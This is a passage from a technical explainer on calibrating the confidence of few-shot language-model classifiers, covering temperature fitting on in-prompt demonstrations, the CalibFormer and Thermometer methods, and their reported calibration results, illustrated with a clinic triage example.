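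Most of the favourable evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, which differ from few-shot classification. The letter of the right option carries no meaning and varies from question to question, so a model's learned bias towards one class rarely shows. A clinic's labels are meaningful words, and urgent messages are rare. An exam question also has one right answer, which a knowledgeable model can give with high confidence, while a short patient message may not contain enough information to tell whether it is urgent. Luo and colleagues' prompts for these questions also had no demonstrations.

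Base models can also be badly calibrated in few-shot classification, as LLaMA was in the 2023 tests described earlier, and they can favour some labels, as GPT-3 did. If a clinic uses such a biased model's probabilities as its confidence scores, it copies the bias too. DACA copies less of it, because a single temperature cannot favour one class, but a wrong reference still produces a wrong temperature. The clinic could first check the base model on its own demonstrations, though a handful of labels would reveal only large errors.

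## Using the demonstrations as a small validation set

Every few-shot prompt already contains a few labelled examples from the task. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it predicts the third demonstration's label, it has seen only the first two demonstrations and the third message. The clinic can check the class probabilities at that point against the label it already has. Repeating this for every demonstration gives a very small test of the classifier.

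Statisticians call this the prequential approach. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* attributes it to Dawid and explains that, unlike cross-validation, it predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones. With an open model, one run over the prompt yields all the predictions. With a hosted model that returns no probabilities for the prompt itself, the user needs an extra request for each demonstration, but a clinic that always uses the same prompt makes those requests only once.

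The approach is label-free only in the sense that the clinic labels nothing new. It uses each demonstration's label twice, to teach the model and to check it. Perez and colleagues reserve the term "true few-shot learning" for methods that use only the examples given for the task, and put methods that also learn from other datasets in a separate category. Fitting a temperature to the demonstrations belongs in the first category and the learned calibrators below belong in the second, so comparing them partly measures the value of labels from other tasks.

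### Fitting a temperature inside the prompt

Suppose the clinic's prompt has six demonstrations, and the model predicts each from the ones before it:

| Message | Right class | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | urgent | urgent | 0.70 |
| Demonstration 2 | routine | urgent | 0.80 |
| Demonstration 3 | urgent | urgent | 0.90 |
| Demonstration 4 | routine | routine | 0.85 |
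| Demonstration 5 | urgent | routine | 0.90 |
| Demonstration 6 | routine | routine | 0.95 |
| New message | unknown | urgent | 0.95 |

The model is right on four of six demonstrations, with a mean confidence of 0.85. Dhar and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the six labels, as in ordinary temperature scaling. The temperature here is about 2.7, which lowers the new message's confidence from 0.95 to 0.75.

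The result can depend heavily on a single label. If the model had classified demonstration 5 correctly with the same confidence, the best temperature would be 1.0, and the new message would keep its confidence of 0.95. If the model had classified all six correctly, the search would stop at the lowest temperature it allows, 0.01, and the confidence would rise to almost exactly 1.

The six predictions are also not independent, because they share a context. An odd first demonstration can mislead the model on all the later ones. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.2, six predictions give as much information about accuracy as three independent ones, but the fit adds up their losses as if all six were independent. The model also makes the first prediction with no demonstrations and the prediction for the new input with six, and its calibration can change as demonstrations are added.

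Dhar and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which predicts every demonstration's label from the same number of other demonstrations. With nine demonstrations, it predicts each label from four randomly chosen others. The contexts used in the fit are then all the same length, but they still overlap and are about half as long as the full context, and each prediction needs a separate run of the model.

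Both versions cut the average smooth ECE of Phi-4-mini-instruct from 25.7 to 9.1 points, so the extra runs did not improve the result for that model. On better-calibrated models, the results are mixed. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the first version lowered ECE from 10.2 to 7.3 points but raised the Brier score from 0.308 to 0.321. For Gemini-2.5-flash, ECE fell from 12.2 to 8.2 points, but the Brier score rose from 0.246 to 0.261.

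The test design probably explains this. Each test input had its own demonstrations and so its own temperature, and by chance some temperatures were too high and others too low. These errors partly cancel when ECE averages over predictions with similar confidence, but the Brier score penalises each one. A clinic with one fixed prompt would have only one temperature, and if it was wrong, every message would get the same bad correction.

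Other small-sample tests also give reason for caution. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, fitted a temperature to 20 labelled examples at a time. ECE rose in all three combinations of model and dataset, for instance from 5.9 to 9.4 points for PaLM 2 when judging whether one sentence follows from another. As in the Amazon test, ECE was fairly small before fitting, at 6 to 11 points. Perez and colleagues used the prequential loss on five examples to choose between prompts. Even when they averaged over all 120 orders of the examples, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 55% of the time for most model sizes.

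### How CalibFormer works

Six noisy outcomes are easier to interpret with some experience of how language models usually err. CalibFormer, the calibrator of Dhar and colleagues, gets that experience from other tasks. It is a small transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, with 12 layers and 0.61 million parameters. It takes five numbers for each position in the prompt:

1. the probability of the predicted class,
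2. the probability of the second most likely class,
3. whether the previous prediction was right (1 or 0),
4. the probability the model had given to the right class at the previous position, g,
5. the squared shortfall of that probability, (1 − g)².

The first position has no predecessor, so its last three numbers are fixed at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. For the clinic's prompt, the input is:

| Position | Top class | Second class | Previous right? | g | (1 − g)² |
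|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| New message | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The network processes the rows in order and can use only the current and earlier rows at each step. Its output for the last row estimates the probability that the prediction for the new message is right. Suppose this is 0.70. The clinic's referral rule sends a message with a 0.95 probability of being urgent straight to a doctor, but sends one at 0.70 to the nurse first.

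The last step turns this single confidence into probabilities for all the classes. A binary search finds the logit multiplier that gives the top class the predicted confidence. For the clinic's message the multiplier is about 0.29, which gives 0.70 for urgent and 0.30 for routine. If three classes start at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a predicted confidence of 0.70 changes them to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Ordinary temperature scaling instead starts with a temperature and computes the confidence from it.

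The last step applies a positive multiplier, which can't change the predicted class. Suppose that in a two-class task, CalibFormer estimates that an "urgent" prediction has only a 35% chance of being right. "Routine" is then the better answer, but the multiplier can't push the probability of "urgent" below 0.5, so the final probabilities end up close to 0.5 each.

CalibFormer also has no information about which class is which, so one calibrator can work on tasks with 2 classes or 60. But if demonstration 2 had been an urgent message that the model called routine with confidence 0.80, every number in the table would be the same, so the calibrator cannot learn that a model misses urgent messages but rarely raises false alarms. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* uses predictions from the same positions and keeps a separate value for every class, but its network learns from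 labelled examples of the target task.

### Training on other tasks

Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) and ten labelled tasks, including sentiment, news topics, emotions and toxicity. For each pair of model and task, they generated 5,000 prompts with 20 demonstrations each. Half the prompts used random demonstrations, and half used demonstrations similar to the test input. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of "right" and "wrong" at each position from the sixth onwards, because with fewer than five earlier outcomes the network would memorise typical accuracies. They used four more labelled tasks to choose the best saved version.

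The three training models were overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers altered some of the data. One alteration divides all the logits in a prompt by a random number between 1 and at most 2, which lowers the confidence and can make an accurate model underconfident. The other replaces the true labels with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. Drawing from the unchanged probabilities would make the model calibrated by construction, whereas drawing at a temperature of 3 would make a prediction with confidence 0.95 right only about 73% of the time. Varying this temperature can produce anything from near-perfect calibration to severe overconfidence.

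### Results on unseen tasks and models

The test used eight classification tasks and four models that had played no part in training. These are the averages with randomly chosen demonstrations, as smooth ECE in points:

| Model | No correction | Temperature, from earlier demonstrations | Temperature, from a random half | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
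| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The Gemini row covers only four of the tasks. When the demonstrations resembled the test input, CalibFormer's averages were between 4.0 and 6.1 points. CalibFormer also had the best average Brier score for every model, so its advantage over in-prompt temperatures holds on both metrics. On Phi-4-mini-instruct, averaging over five orders of the demonstrations left an error of 21.4 points, and in-context calibration increased the error.

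The largest correction was for Phi-4-mini-instruct on WildGuard, where calibration error fell from 46.5 to 9.3 points. The model's answers were as poor as before, but a rule that refers low-confidence answers to a person would now refer most of them.

CalibFormer did not always win. On When2Call, the tool-calling task, it left Phi-4-mini-instruct with an error of 13.1 points, compared with 11.4 for the better temperature. Qwen-3.5-9B was already well calibrated on some tasks, and in three cases CalibFormer made it worse:

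| Qwen-3.5-9B | No correction | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, random demonstrations | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Amazon reviews, similar demonstrations | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Medical questions, similar demonstrations | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Dhar and colleagues say such differences are generally within the standard error. But with ten runs and standard deviations of about 1 point, the standard error of a difference is about 0.4 points, so the second and third rises are probably real. The rises are small, and temperature scaling did more harm in the same three cases. A user without labels cannot tell whether a model is already calibrated, so CalibFormer is a safer default than temperature scaling.

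Gemini-2.5-flash was the only commercial model in the test, and several of the strongest current commercial models return no token probabilities. To simulate this, Dhar and colleagues estimated Phi-4-mini-instruct's probabilities from 20 sampled labels. CalibFormer handled the noise in these estimates better than temperature scaling did. The correct class may not appear in 20 samples, and the log-likelihood then penalizes the prediction so heavily that a single such prediction can determine the temperature.

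### Where the improvement comes from

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method and measured the average error over the eight tasks, the three open models and 5 to 15 demonstrations:

| Version | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 18.12 |
| Full CalibFormer | 5.41 |
| Only confidence and correctness as input | 5.47 |
| Logistic regression on averages | 5.74 |
| No altered training data | 5.72 |
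| Half the training tasks | 5.83 |
| Predicts a temperature instead of a confidence | 7.50 |
| Input also describes the meaning of the texts | 8.46 |

The transformer matters little, since logistic regression on seven numbers (the new message's top two probabilities and the averages of the five features over the demonstrations) comes within a third of a point of it. Most of the benefit comes from learning on other tasks how a handful of outcomes relates to later accuracy. Adding a numerical description of the texts made the calibrator worse on new tasks, because it could then memorise what its training tasks looked like. When the researchers scrambled those descriptions during training so that only similarities between texts remained, the error fell to 5.70, which was still no better than leaving them out.

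### Thermometer

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, also learn from labelled tasks, but their method takes the language model's internal state as input and uses no labels from the target task. A small network converts the final hidden state for each unlabelled input into a temperature. The average over all the inputs becomes the temperature for the task:

T = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(hₙ)

Here hₙ is the hidden state for input n and ψ is the network. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the answers on the labelled tasks, with a penalty on very small or very large temperatures. The network can identify the type of task and apply the correction that suited similar tasks.

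To test it, Shen and colleagues left out one task at a time, trained on the others and measured ECE on the missing one. They compared it with a single temperature fitted to the same training tasks. The last column shows a temperature fitted to the test task's own labels, which is the best a temperature could do:

| Model and benchmark | No correction | One temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Test task's labels |
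|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 57 MMLU subjects | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, 23 BIG-bench tasks | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, 57 MMLU subjects | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, 23 BIG-bench tasks | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |

On MMLU, Thermometer beat a temperature fitted to the target task's labels when there were fewer than about 30 labels. Its calibration error fell sharply as the number of training tasks grew from five to ten, and more slowly after that. On BIG-bench, whose tasks are much more varied than MMLU's exam subjects, it did no better for Llama 2 than a single temperature taken from other tasks.

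Temperatures predicted from Llama 2 7B also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. But the network accepts only hidden states of one size, and these states are organised differently in other model families, so a new network has to be trained for each family. The method also cannot be used with a model whose hidden states are unavailable. Dhar and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason, and because it is unclear how to apply it to labels of several tokens.

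Shen and colleagues prove that the average temperature converges quickly as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. This bounds the sampling error, but not the error that arises if the network predicts poor temperatures for a new kind of task.

### What transfer assumes

A calibrator trained on other tasks relies on the new task's pattern of errors resembling one from training. Dhar and colleagues checked this by plotting average confidence and accuracy at each position for many model–task pairs. Training data from three models and ten tasks covered the region of the unseen pairs much better than data from two models and five tasks. A clinic could not run this check, because the check requires average accuracy over many labelled prompts.

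Two other studies tested transfer between more similar datasets. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained small predictors on the hidden states of five open models to estimate whether an answer would be right. The predictors transferred to new datasets within the same domain, such as factual recall or mathematics. Li and colleagues trained a language model to take 20 unlabelled examples and predict how accurate another model would be above each confidence cut-off. On unseen domains, its cut-offs reached a target of 90% accuracy in 74% of cases, compared with 63% for a single average curve. But those domains were new combinations of genre and language within one task, so they differed much less than news topics and patient messages do.

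A learned calibrator can also become less useful when the model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reused one on versions of a model from different stages of training, and ECE stayed between 9.2 and 11.9 points. On models trained by two other methods, the calibrator helped consistently with one, but its benefit faded at later training stages of the other. Larger shifts in the models' internal states also reduced the benefit. CalibFormer does not use internal states, so a supplier's update to the model should affect it only through the probabilities.

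No theory guarantees any of this for CalibFormer. Most analyses of in-context learning assume independent examples, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses do not cover the correlated predictions inside a prompt.

The demonstrations must also resemble the inputs that follow, but people rarely choose them that way. Suppose the clinic's classifier recognises 60% of urgent messages and 95% of routine ones. If half the demonstrations are urgent, it will classify about 78% of them correctly. In an inbox where 5% of messages are urgent, its overall accuracy is 93%, but it is right on 98% of the messages it labels routine and only 39% of those it labels urgent. A calibrator that is fitted to these demonstrations and does not distinguish between the classes would assign both kinds of prediction a confidence near 78% if their raw confidences were similar. Drawing the demonstrations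 at random from the inbox would correct the proportions, but about three out of four prompts with six demonstrations would then contain no urgent messages.
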